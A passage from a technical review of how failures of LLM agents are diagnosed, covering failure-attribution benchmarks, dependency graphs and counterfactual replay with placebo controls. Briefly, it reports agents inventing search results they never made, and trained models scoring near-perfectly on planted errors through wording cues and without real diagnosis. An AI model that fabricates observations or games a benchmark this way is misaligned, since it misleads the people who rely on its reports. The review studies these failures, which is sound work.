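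The sales agent could check the file's date, the heading of the currency column, or whether the old page is still on the site. We assume that these checks settle b1, b2 and b3 respectively. If errors are independent, the five possible combinations have an entropy of 1.42 bits. The date has a 16 per cent chance of showing that the file is current, in which case b2 and b3 must both be false and no uncertainty is left. It has an 84 per cent chance of showing that the file is stale, which leaves four combinations with an entropy of 0.94 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 0.84 × 0.94, or 0.79 bits, so checking the date should reduce the entropy by 0.63 bits on average.

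The table below shows the results of the same calculation for the other checks. The last two columns show how many checks the agent would need on average to settle all three beliefs, if it chose well after the first check.

| First check | Expected fall, independent errors | Expected fall, shared note | Checks needed, independent errors | Checks needed, shared note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File date (b1) | 0.63 bits | 0.97 bits | 2.7 | 1.8 |
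| Currency (b2) | 0.80 bits | 0.94 bits | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Old page (b3) | 0.80 bits | 0.94 bits | 2.1 | 2.0 |

With independent errors, the agent should check the currency or the old page first, even though the stale file is the most likely culprit. It is already fairly sure about the file, so checking the date would probably only confirm what it expects. If the currency turns out to be right, the agent can infer that the file is stale, because no other belief on the list would explain the wrong total. With the shared note, the date becomes the best first check, because there is now a 60 per cent chance that the file is current, and that result would settle the whole diagnosis without further checks. An agent that wrongly assumes independence may therefore waste a check as well as favour the wrong diagnosis.

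Some checks use more resources than others, so *HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) divides the expected fall in entropy from each check by the resources it uses. The paper's program, also called HESP, guides language-model agents that investigate security alerts. In the experiments, each alert came from a simulated web service and had one of eight hidden causes, such as an attack or a false alarm. The agent had ten possible checks. HESP tracked the probability of each cause and ran the check with the highest ratio, even if the language model proposed a different one. In one case, the cause was an administration panel left open to the public. After two checks returned normal results, three causes each had a probability of about 33 per cent. A third check raised the probability of the open panel to 97 per cent.

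When the small model Qwen2.5-7B chose its own checks, it reached a correct verdict backed by evidence in at most 12.5 per cent of cases. With HESP, it did so in every case. Random checks beat the model's own choices by 56 percentage points. Choosing checks by expected information added another 26 to 35 points for every model that could reach a verdict by itself.

These results depended on where the probabilities came from. Liu and Wang ran every check on cases with known causes and counted the results, and as few as five runs per case were enough. When they instead asked the model to estimate the probabilities, the success rate was only 7 to 38 per cent. This suggests that the sales agent should take figures such as "5 per cent" from records of past reports rather than estimate them itself. The models had between 7 and 72 billion parameters and were much weaker than frontier models, so a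 stronger model might estimate better. Each alert had only one cause, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles several faults at once.

### Why the smallest diagnosis can mislead

People often prefer the diagnosis with the fewest faults. This makes sense if faults are rare, independent and about equally common, because each additional fault then makes a diagnosis much less likely. But a diagnosis with more faults can be more likely if the errors aren't independent, as with the shared note, or if some errors are more common than others. For example, if the sales file were stale only once in 200 reports and all errors were independent, {b2, b3} would be more than twice as likely as {b1} alone.

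A small diagnosis can also be correct but incomplete. Suppose the errors are independent and the agent confirms that the file is stale. There is still a 19 per cent chance that b2, b3 or both are also false (1 − 0.90 × 0.90). If the agent replaces only the file, the new report may fail too, and the agent may wrongly conclude that the file was never the problem. In the analysis of 95 failed multi-agent runs described earlier, 34 had a second, independent fault.

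De Kleer and Williams give a worked example in which a single fault looks almost certain and is wrong. They use the circuit of three multipliers and two adders, but now two components are faulty. Multiplier M2 gives a result that is 2 too low, and adder A2 gives one that is 2 too high. The errors cancel at the output G, which shows the expected 12. Each component has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, and GDE proceeds as follows:

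1. It measures the output F and finds 10 instead of 12. A1, M1 and M2 are now equally likely single faults, at 32 per cent each.
2. It measures G and finds 12, as expected. That makes M2 look innocent, so A1 and M1 rise to 48 per cent each.
3. It measures X, the output of M1, and finds the correct value of 6. The diagnosis {A1} rises to 94 per cent.
4. It measures Y, the output of M2, and finds 4 instead of 6. M2 must be faulty, and so must at least one other component.
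5. It measures Z, the output of M3, and finds the correct value of 6. The true diagnosis, {A2, M2}, rises to 97 per cent.

A program that stopped at 90 per cent would have replaced A1, which was working. The 94 per cent figure was calculated correctly from the evidence at that point, and faults that cancel each other are rare. But checking Y is still worthwhile if replacing the wrong part is expensive.

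Some methods for diagnosing agents are designed to favor a single fault. If a failed step received poor input from several earlier steps, Guo and colleagues' program blames only the one with the lowest quality score. *HPFA* (2026), a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, treats later repairable steps as consequences of the first, similar to the convention for the decisive step. These conventions give developers one place to start but leave out a second, unrelated error.

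### When the evidence can't settle the question

Choosing good checks helps only if an agent can use the available observations to distinguish the possible faults, a property called *diagnosability*. If every client paid in euros this month, for example, the record of the run contains no evidence of how the sales agent would have handled dollars.

In *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?*, Zhu and Chang (2026) studied this problem with a simulated agent that sets hotel prices. Its policy works like a large table, with a price level for each combination of time, remaining rooms and market conditions. They divided the table into 24 regions and ran the agent at three levels of demand, which gave 72 combinations of region and demand, or *units*. They planted faults by shifting some of a region's prices one level up or down. The diagnostic program saw only summaries of the agent's behaviour.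 If the agent rarely entered a region, those summaries would look much the same with or without a fault there.

The program therefore had to pass each unit through two gates before interpreting its data:

- **The reference gate** required enough data from normal operation. Zhu and Chang split the fault-free runs into 15 batches, and a unit needed at least 12 records in at least 14 of them.
- **The runtime gate** required enough data for a fair comparison. A unit needed at least 12 records from the fault-free runs and 12 from the current runs, in the same batch, for at least 14 of the 15 batches.

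If a unit failed either gate, the program *abstained*, meaning it gave no verdict on that unit. This is different from reporting that it found no fault.

Of the 72 units, 55 passed the reference gate and the program abstained on the other 17. When Zhu and Chang compared two sets of fault-free runs, 54 of the 55 also passed the runtime gate. The program raised no false alarms on the 20 regions represented among those 54 units, but with so few regions the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

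Passing both gates did not guarantee that the program would detect a fault. When the altered prices accounted for about 15 per cent of the agent's usual visits to a region, the program detected the fault in none of the 54 units. At about 50 per cent it detected the fault in 35 or 37, depending on how Zhu and Chang chose the altered prices, and at 95 per cent in all 54. The share of visits affected predicted detection better than the number of prices changed. A small error in a belief the agent uses often can therefore be easier to find than a large error in one it rarely uses.

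Zhu and Chang originally meant to show the value of computing exact minimal hitting sets. They compared an exact solver with a greedy method in 12 scenarios. The two chose the same components in all 12 and were exactly right in nine. They agreed because the evidence had already isolated the fault. One of the tests changed a single component and then checked only that component's behaviour, which produced a conflict set with one member. Any hitting set must include that member, so both solvers had to choose it.

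The result shows that a precise test can matter more than a better solver. For the sales agent, checking the currency heading would help more than a cleverer analysis of the same two symptoms. Zhu and Chang leave open whether greedy methods are as good as exact ones when the evidence is ambiguous. Their study used only one simulator and measured whether the program detects faults, not how accurately it locates them.

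Abstention is also useful in deployed systems. *CARE* (2026) describes a process for using customer-service agents' failures to improve them. Where possible, the process replays a failed case, changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. If this doesn't isolate the cause, the case keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". Without such a label, the process might attribute a broken tool's failure to the model and train the model to work around it.

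### When experts disagree about the cause

Even people who can read the whole record of a run may name different steps as the cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often because there is no single right answer. The researchers built MP-Bench, a collection of 289 runs, and had three experts independently review every step of each run. The experts marked the steps that were wrong, gave their reasons and described what the agent should have done.

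Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16 per cent were marked by all three, 28 per cent by two and 56 per cent by one. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60 per cent. The experts disagreed, according to In and colleagues, because they had different views of what a correct approach was. In their example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so they blame different steps.

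In and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with a single accepted answer make language models look worse than they are, because a model can lose marks for a reasonable answer. On MP-Bench, each model analysed each run three times, and the steps were ranked by how often it named them. The score, from 0 to 1, is higher when the steps that most experts marked are at the top of the list. On longer runs from hand-built systems, the models scored between 0.29 and 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random lists. On shorter runs from automatically built systems, they scored between 0.39 and 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random lists. Combining three different models raised the best scores slightly, to 0.50 on the longer runs and 0.82 on the shorter ones.

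The claim is partly right, but "several possible causes" can describe quite different situations:

| Situation | In the sales report | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is incomplete | Either {b1} or {b2, b3} explains the symptoms | Check the file or the currency |
| Several beliefs are false | The file is stale and its amounts are in dollars | Correct both |
| Several strategies would have worked | The agent could have converted the dollars itself or asked for a file in euros | Choose either |

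MP-Bench is mainly meant to capture the last situation, in which experts who give different diagnoses can both be right and no further observation would show otherwise. If several beliefs are false, however, an expert who names only one of them has given an incomplete answer. And if the evidence is incomplete, at least one of two conflicting diagnoses is wrong. A benchmark that accepts every expert's answer can't distinguish these cases.

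Some of the disagreement also comes from the experts' instructions, which were to mark every incorrect action, including repeats of the same error, rather than the step that decided the outcome. Two experts could agree on what ruined a run and still differ on which minor mistakes to mark. Some of the steps that only one expert marked may be errors that the others overlooked.

Accepting more answers also makes the task easier. In a run of 33 steps, the average for the hand-built systems, a random guess has a 3 per cent chance of being right if one step is accepted and a 15 per cent chance if five are. To account for this, MP-Bench includes scores for random lists, which the models clearly beat in most cases. But In and colleagues don't give single-answer scores for the same models on the same runs. They compare their results with an older benchmark that used different runs, models and scoring,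 so the comparison can't show how much requiring a single answer lowered scores. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) criticised another benchmark, Aegis, which asks for a set of faulty agents, for scoring too leniently.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim better by asking experts to name a single step, the earliest one that introduced a decisive error which nobody later repaired. The runs averaged 156 steps. When two people annotated the same run, they chose the same step in 40 per cent of cases and were more than 20 steps apart in 38 per cent. People thus disagree a great deal even about a single, precisely defined cause. A benchmark's final labels can hide this disagreement, because annotators often settle uncertain cases by discussion, as they did for Chen and colleagues.

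But the disagreement doesn't account for all of the programs' errors. If it did, the programs should have matched the experts about as often as the experts matched each other. The best program on LongRCA Bench matched the final label in 24 per cent of runs, compared with 40 per cent agreement between annotators. Guo and colleagues studied much shorter workflows, of about four to six steps on average. Their experts agreed on the cause in 81 per cent of comparisons, and their program was right in 72 per cent of cases. Both comparisons are rough, since the figures for people and programs come from somewhat different measurements, and neither program used a frontier model.

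## How accurately do language models find the step that went wrong?

On benchmarks for failure attribution, the best recent language models find the exact step that went wrong in about half of short failed runs and about 40% of long ones. They name the responsible agent more often. *Step accuracy* is the share of runs in which a model names the exact step marked in the benchmark, and *agent accuracy* is the share in which it names the marked agent.

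Benchmarks test whether models can identify the step that went wrong, rather than the false belief behind it, partly because steps are easy to score. Every step has a number in the log, so a program can check an answer instantly. Descriptions of a false belief are harder to score because two of them can differ in wording and still mean the same thing.

### Who&When and its three methods

Most of this research uses Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs. The agents in those runs were answering questions from two sets of research tasks, GAIA and AssistantBench. In 126 runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of specialist agents for each question. The other 58 runs, known as "hand-crafted", come from Magentic-One, a fixed team in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands.

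The benchmark's creators tried three ways of getting a language model to find the decisive step:

- **All-at-once:** The model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step-by-step:** The model reads one more step at a time and stops when it thinks the decisive mistake has just happened.
- **Binary search:** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. A log of 32 steps takes five decisions.

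Reading one step at a time lets the model focus on a single decision, but it can't tell whether the agents repaired an error later. If the model picks the wrong half early in a binary search, it can't find the error afterwards. In 2025, the best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step that went wrong, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

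### Scores for recent models

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6) and Anthropic (Opus and Sonnet) on part of Who&When. They used direct prompting, meaning that they simply asked the model for the answer. The short runs are CaptainAgent's, with nine steps on average, and the long ones are Magentic-One's, with 29. The figures are percentages:

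| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 52 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | 51 | 57 | 25 |
| Opus 5 | 67 | 51 | 82 | 36 |
| Opus 4.8 | 62 | 46 | 79 | 39 |
| Sonnet 5 | 57 | 43 | 68 | 29 |

Judging from the unrounded percentages, the test used about 63 short runs and 28 long ones. GPT-5.6 Terra therefore found the step in only one more short run than Opus 5. Opus 4.8 found it in 11 of the 28 long runs, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 58 per cent. The table shows roughly how accurate these models are, but not which is best. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

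All five models did much better than chance. A random guess would be right about 11 per cent of the time in a run of nine steps and 3 per cent of the time in a run of 29. Seven small open models, with up to 7 billion parameters, scored close to that, at 8 to 22 per cent on the short runs and 0 to 11 per cent on the long ones. The weakest commercial model scored about twice as high as the best small one. Despite this gap, Zheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not rise consistently with a model's size or capability, which is true among the small models. They also found that models' activations contain more information about the faulty step than the models' answers do, which a later section discusses.

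*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a stronger model can score lower. Bi and colleagues planted errors in 303 runs and asked models to find them step by step. GPT-5.1 found about 2 per cent, while the older GPT-4o found about 11 per cent. Some low scores may reflect a different choice of step rather than a misunderstanding of the failure. Who&When usually marks the first mistake as the step that went wrong. When Bi and colleagues ran their own diagnostic tool on it with GPT-5.1, many of the answers they examined named a later step in the same chain of events, such as a failed check or the submission of the final answer.

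Near misses are common. *DeFA* tested three large Chinese models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, on all 184 runs. With the all-at-once method, they named the exact step in 15 to 18 per cent of runs, but came within one step in about 46 per cent and within three steps in 61 to 73 per cent. A developer could use such an answer by reading the neighbouring steps, but an agent that automatically corrected the named step would usually correct the wrong one.

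### Fuller logs and longer runs

Some failures in Who&When are hard to attribute because its logs leave out the agents' inputs. If the sales agent's log contained only the total, for example, nobody could tell whether the column heading included "USD".

Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs that includes the agents' inputs, instructions and tools as well as their outputs. They gave the logs to a diagnostic agent that could search them for relevant passages. With the full logs, it identified the step that went wrong in 30 per cent of runs and the agent responsible in 66 per cent. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 17 and 54 per cent.

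In these tests, the diagnostic agent knew the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, step accuracy was 26 per cent. That figure is more relevant to an agent diagnosing its own failure, since an agent that already had the answer would seldom need to run the task. Letting the diagnostic agent re-run parts of the failed task raised accuracy by two or three percentage points.

People also found the task difficult. Before discussing their answers, TraceElephant's annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

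Finding the wrong step is even harder in longer runs. LongRCA Bench, described earlier, is Zhang and colleagues' collection of 1,140 failures in coding, web, travel-planning and other tasks. Half of the errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end of the run. Using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five existing methods found the right step in 3 to 13 per cent of these runs, compared with 30 to 36 per cent on Who&When. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so length may not explain the whole gap.

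In one failure, similar to the sales agent's currency error, a travel-planning agent looked up accommodation and recorded nightly prices as if they covered a two-night stay. Later checks corrected an arithmetic error in the food and activity budget but left the accommodation total unchanged. To find the source, a model must trace the error in the final budget back to a misunderstanding many steps earlier.

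Zhang and colleagues' method, RCTA, first summarises sections of the log and picks out suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps and the instructions the agents had received. This lets the model check whether an agent introduced an error or followed a faulty instruction. RCTA raised step accuracy to 24 per cent.

RCTA also correctly identified the responsible role, such as planner or web browser, in 51 per cent of runs. But a program that always picked the role most often blamed for each type of task would have been right in 40 per cent. High accuracy in identifying the role can therefore come largely from knowing which role usually fails.

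### Problems with the labels

All these scores are accurate only if the benchmark's labels are right. One objection, from In and colleagues, is that a failure can have several defensible explanations. Some of Who&When's labels also have a more basic problem.

Wang and colleagues searched all 184 logs with a script and found that 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs ended when the orchestrator crashed after the model provider's content filter rejected one of its requests. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software still printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Who&When attributes four of these 25 failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to another agent, usually the web browser.

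The 21 labels may still be right. The web browser may have made a real mistake earlier, and without that mistake the team might have finished before the crash. But each label has to name an agent, so a method that correctly blamed the filter for ending the run would lose marks. The problem affects nearly half of the long runs and none of the short ones, which makes the low scores on long runs harder to interpret.

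Planting errors avoids some of this uncertainty. In *Who&When Pro*, which Liu and colleagues presented in July 2026, all 12,326 failed runs started as successes. The researchers replayed each successful run exactly up to a chosen step, made the agent err at that step and let the run continue. They kept only the runs that the error turned from success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), a later attribution study. The label therefore comes from an experiment rather than an annotator's judgement. The runs cover text, images and video, and include 18 kinds of planted error.

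Models score much higher on Who&When Pro. The three Chinese models found 68 to 72 per cent of the faulty steps in a sample of 300 of its text runs, compared with at most 18 per cent in Who&When with the all-at-once method. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), a study that trains models for attribution, leaves out the single-agent runs because scores on them are already close to the maximum.

Part of the reason is that the runs are short, averaging 7.5 steps, and contain one planted error. Planting an error can also leave clues. For *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scored each step from its words alone, without seeing the task or the rest of the run. On 311 runs of ALFAgent, which carries out household tasks in a text game, the classifier found the planted error every time, while GPT-4.1 found it in 59 per cent of runs. On 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents,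 the classifier found the error in 95 per cent.

A reader normally has to compare steps to recognise such errors. In one ALFAgent run, the agent says a book is ready to be placed, which is wrong only because it has not found the book yet. The classifier's input did not include the earlier step in which the book was missing. It relied on the wording of the faulty step, including common words such as "already", "so" and "now".

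ALFAgent's logs contain another clue, because the agent's written reasoning stops right after the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained two models on the labels, twice each, and all four versions scored nearly 100 per cent. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, lost at most 9 points. The clue therefore matters mainly for models trained on these labels, which can get a nearly perfect score without learning to diagnose errors.

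Natural errors don't seem to have such recognisable wording. AFTraj, another benchmark, contains both kinds, and Xu and Gao tested a word-based classifier against GPT-4.1 on 163 of its failures:

| Method | Planted errors found | Natural errors found | All errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 66% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% | 50% |

The two methods tie overall only because the benchmark contains about twice as many planted errors as natural ones. All the coding failures were planted and most natural failures came from other tasks, so the type of task may explain some of the difference. But in a separate test on 468 failures of a single type, the wording again helped only with planted errors. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method will find natural ones.

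### Following the error through the run

A model that reads a log as one long text can easily mistake the step where an error appears for the step that caused it. Several methods therefore start by drawing a *dependency graph*, which links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used. In the sales report, the graph would link the wrong total to the step that added up the amounts and to the step that opened the file. The step that built the table wouldn't be among these, so it couldn't have caused the wrong total. Truth maintenance systems use recorded reasons in much the same way, but with these methods a language model has to work out most of the links after the run.

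*DeFA* does this in four stages:

1. It links related steps. Rules connect a tool request with its result, for example, and a language model identifies where one step used information from another.
2. The model flags steps that may have violated the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each flagged step got its information and which later steps used the result.
4. It compares the candidates, asking whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point and whether this would have saved the run.

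With the three Chinese models, DeFA found the step that went wrong in 49 to 53 per cent of Who&When runs, 8 to 10 percentage points more than the best of seven other methods with the same model. On the sample from Who&When Pro, it reached 76 to 80 per cent, a lead of 4 to 8 points.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method called CHIEF. It divides the task into subtasks and has a language model write down what each should have achieved. These descriptions serve as the system description in model-based diagnosis. CHIEF then works backwards through the subtasks that fell short, narrows the search to particular agents and steps, and discards errors that the agents later repaired.

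CHIEF found the right step in 52 per cent of the short runs in Who&When and 29 per cent of the long ones, more than any of the eight methods compared with it. But to divide up the tasks, it uses human-written solutions to questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, the collections that also supplied Who&When's questions. An agent working on a new kind of task would have no such examples.

Direct prompting of newer models gives similar results. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Terra reached 52 per cent on short runs and Opus 4.8 reached 39 per cent on long ones without a graph. The comparison is rough because the models and the selection of runs differ, but it suggests better models have helped about as much as better methods. DeFA's gains are more convincing because the competing methods used the same models.

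Using a graph can also make a model less accurate. FALAT, which follows dependencies too, found only 3 per cent of the faulty steps in LongRCA Bench, while the plain all-at-once method found 8 per cent with the same model. One missing or invented link can hide the source of an error, and a long run has many places where such mistakes can occur.

Some graphs show several errors instead of just one. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates *anomalies*, such as a harmless repeated search, from *errors* that contributed to the failure. Its program, CEG-Agent, shows how the errors caused or worsened one another and estimates how much fixing each one alone would help. On 100 runs, its graphs scored 9 points higher on average than those of general-purpose agents such as Claude Code and Codex, or 5 points higher under stricter scoring. Claude Code and Codex also helped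 produce the reference graphs used for scoring. Graphs that human experts drew for the same runs had a similarity score of 71.5 with the reference graphs, so the references are reasonable but far from exact.

Other refinements give smaller gains. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that examines how agents used the information available to them. The method averaged 57.6 per cent step accuracy over five sets of natural and planted failures, compared with 52.0 per cent for all-at-once prompting.

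### Comparing failures with successes

Another approach is to look for what failed runs share and successful runs lack. FAMAS, which Ge and colleagues introduced in 2025, repeats a task many times and gives each action a suspicion score based on how it varies across the runs. Programmers use the same idea, called *spectrum analysis*, to find faulty lines of code.

Suppose the sales agent produces the report ten times and gets it wrong in six. It builds a table in all ten runs, so that step doesn't explain why only some runs failed. If it skipped the currency heading in all six failures and in only one success, skipping the heading becomes the main suspect. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, FAMAS works well on long runs, but the repetitions make it expensive and it finds correlations rather than causes. For instance, the agent might skip the heading only when the file is very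 large, and the file's size might cause the wrong total.

The comparison also requires some successful runs. If the agent always assumes that amounts are in euros, it will get a dollar report wrong all ten times. Comparing those runs can't reveal the belief that caused the failures, because the agent held it in every run.

Two newer methods learn from successful runs in advance, so they don't have to repeat the failed task. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes DuoTrace, which trains a small model on successful runs to learn what normal steps look like. DuoTrace then flags the steps in a failed run that don't fit and gives them to a language model for the final decision. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) likewise trains a model on 103 successful runs and tests it on Who&When and on 88 failed runs. There were originally 100 failed runs,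 but 12 were excluded because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure.

These methods are best suited to mistakes that look unusual, but many false beliefs lead to ordinary actions. For example, if most sales files are in euros, the agent usually succeeds by adding up the amounts without converting them. The same action is wrong when a file is in dollars, but a model that has learned what successful runs look like may not flag it.

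### From the step to the belief

Methods often find the step that went wrong without identifying the cause. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the right step in 80 per cent of the runs from Who&When Pro but identified the right kind of error, such as a hallucination or an incorrect tool call, in only 41 per cent. All-at-once prompting with the same model found the right step in 70 per cent and the right kind of error in 28 per cent.

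Bi and colleagues found the opposite pattern on errors they planted. Their tool, AgentScope, checks each run for ten kinds of failure. With GPT-5.1, it identified the right step in 31 per cent of runs and the right kind of failure in 46 per cent. But it could list several kinds for one run, and its answer counted as correct if any of them was right.

The kind of error is still much less specific than a belief. As in the landing-gear case, the faulty step alone doesn't show what the agent believed. The sales agent may have added up dollar amounts as if they were euros because it was wrong about the currency, forgot to convert them, or followed another agent's instruction.

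Such differences are common in real failures. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, 40 began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. Another 25 began with something the agent invented, such as the result of a search it never made, and 10 with an observation it misread or ignored. An agent that decides wrongly despite having adequate information may have no false belief to correct, unlike one that invents or misreads a fact.

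Labels that include the reason for an error come closer to identifying the belief that caused it. LongRCA Bench's annotators wrote an explanation for each step they chose, but the benchmark scores only the role and the step number. In the travel-planning case, a model could get full marks by naming step 73 without noticing that the prices were per night.

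## Can re-running a failed task show which belief was at fault?

Re-running a failed task can show that a belief was at fault if the agent succeeds much more often after someone corrects only that belief. A log can't show this by itself, because it covers only the run in which the agent held the false belief. The main difficulties are that the agent may succeed on a second try by luck, and that another false belief can still make it fail after the first is corrected.

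### How counterfactual replay works

*Counterfactual replay* means running the task again from an earlier point with one thing changed. To test whether the sales agent failed because it took the amounts to be in euros (b2), a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a point before the belief had any effect, here just after the agent opened the sales file.
2. Restore the situation at that point, including the agent's context, its files and the website.
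3. Change one thing. This could be a belief in the context ("the amounts are in dollars"), a message from another agent, or an action, such as making the agent read the currency heading.
4. Let the same agent continue without further help, and check the finished report.
5. Repeat this several times with the change and equally often without it, then compare the success rates.

The kind of change affects what the test shows. A note that the amounts are in dollars corrects b2, but it also reminds the agent to think about currency. An agent that knew the amounts were in dollars but forgot to convert them might succeed after this reminder, even though it had no false belief. A control run with a note that mentions currency without correcting anything would help show whether the agent had a false belief or forgot to convert.

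Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history needs an experiment of this kind, or a method that such experiments have validated. Someone who only reads the log can't tell a cause from something that happened to accompany the failure. Researchers often define causes by what would have happened otherwise but don't run the test. For instance, *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step in terms of re-running the task with one action corrected, but as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, its method only estimates the result by reasoning about the log.

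### Telling a repair from a lucky retry

An agent that fails once may succeed the next time with no correction at all. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a *placebo*, a re-run from the same point in which the agent's original action stays in place. Their benchmark simulates the back office of an online shop, where an agent might, for example, work out a refund from an outdated policy. The model under test reads the failed run and chooses one step and one replacement action. The agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from the placebo. The score is

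success rate with the replacement − success rate with the placebo.

Canale and Soulis kept only failures from which the agent rarely recovered unaided. In the placebo runs used to select these 62 failures, the agent succeeded 3.5 per cent of the time on average. The highest-scoring of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model repaired. These may need more than one correction, or the models may have missed an action that would have worked.

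The benchmark discards any free text in the replacement action, so a model can't give the agent advice. It can only make the agent do something, such as look up the current policy. This avoids the reminder problem, but it tests beliefs only indirectly, through what the agent learns from the new action.

Running a task five times with a change and five times without it can reveal large effects but not small ones. Suppose three runs succeed with the change and none succeed without it. If the change made no difference and three of the ten runs were going to succeed anyway, all three would fall in the same group by chance one time in six.

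Some sensible repairs do not clearly beat a plain retry. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports an experiment on 55 failed runs in which the agents' most common error was in arithmetic. Sending the calculation to a calculator the agent already had should have fixed this, but the improvement over a plain retry was small enough to be chance (p = 0.17). Telling the agent to check its work again did beat a plain retry (p = 0.03).

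### What to change and how to score it

Testing every step in this way takes many runs, so some methods first guess where the error is and then test the guess. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a debugger for teams of agents. It splits a failed session into attempts, each starting with a new plan. For each attempt, a language model selects a suspected step and writes a correction to the plan or to an instruction from the lead agent. DoVer then restores the session to that step, inserts the correction and runs the rest three times.

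It judges the suspected cause by these rules:

- **Validated:** at least two of the three runs succeed.
- **Partially validated:** fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents follow the correction and reach about one more milestone than before.
- **Refuted:** fewer than two succeed, and the agents follow the correction in at least two runs without making that much progress.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else, often because the agents didn't or couldn't follow the correction.

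The results, in percentages, depended heavily on the tasks:

| Tasks | Re-runs that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 17.6 | 15.3 | 4.2 | 13.9 | 66.7 |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 17.6 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 21.2 | 57.6 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 27.5 | 34.9 | 12.7 | 23.8 | 28.6 |
| Mathematics problems | 49.0 | – | – | – | – |

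A refuted guess is also useful, because it rules out a suspected cause. In one case, the model suspected that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, which it had already done, and the task failed again. Another case was inconclusive because DoVer told the agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time. After Ma and colleagues gave the agent a tool for jumping to the bottom and improved its handling of PDFs, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

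DoVer compares the new runs with the original failure instead of with placebo runs, so some of its successes may be lucky retries. The experiments used GPT-4o to run the agents and propose the corrections. A stronger model would probably follow corrections more often, leaving fewer inconclusive results.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of the re-run to improve the diagnosis. The method identifies a suspected step, adds a repair message written for that diagnosis, and replays the run. If the outcome changes from failure to success, it compares the two runs to locate the error more precisely. On all four benchmarks tested, it located errors more accurately than the other methods using the same model.

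REFLECT's controls show that a message can help without being right. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent reached the correct answer 78.7 per cent of the time with a correct hint, 46.3 per cent with a placebo message and 35.6 per cent with no message. About a quarter of the hint's apparent benefit therefore came from adding any message at all.

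*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) generates three small corrections for each candidate step and checks whether the task would then succeed, instead of starting with a guess about the log. The step's *causal responsibility score* is 1 if at least one correction leads to success, and 0 otherwise. If several work, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the least text.

It found a repair for 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7 per cent. But it executed the corrected runs only for programming tasks, which account for 201 of those repairs. For the other 354, it predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. These predictions are weaker evidence about causes, because a wrong prediction can make a harmless step look like the cause.

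Counting a step as responsible after a single successful re-run also makes false alarms likely if the agent's runs vary. Suppose each re-run has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding by luck. A harmless step re-run three times would then be wrongly counted as responsible about 27 per cent of the time, and a run with ten harmless steps would almost certainly produce at least one false alarm.

A high repair rate doesn't show that a method finds the causes of failures. On the programming tasks, Self-Refine, which asks the model to criticise and rewrite its own answer, repaired 80 per cent of failures, while CausalFlow repaired 41 per cent. But Self-Refine made larger changes, and replacing most of a program can remove an error without showing where it was.

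### A successful repair may not mark the cause

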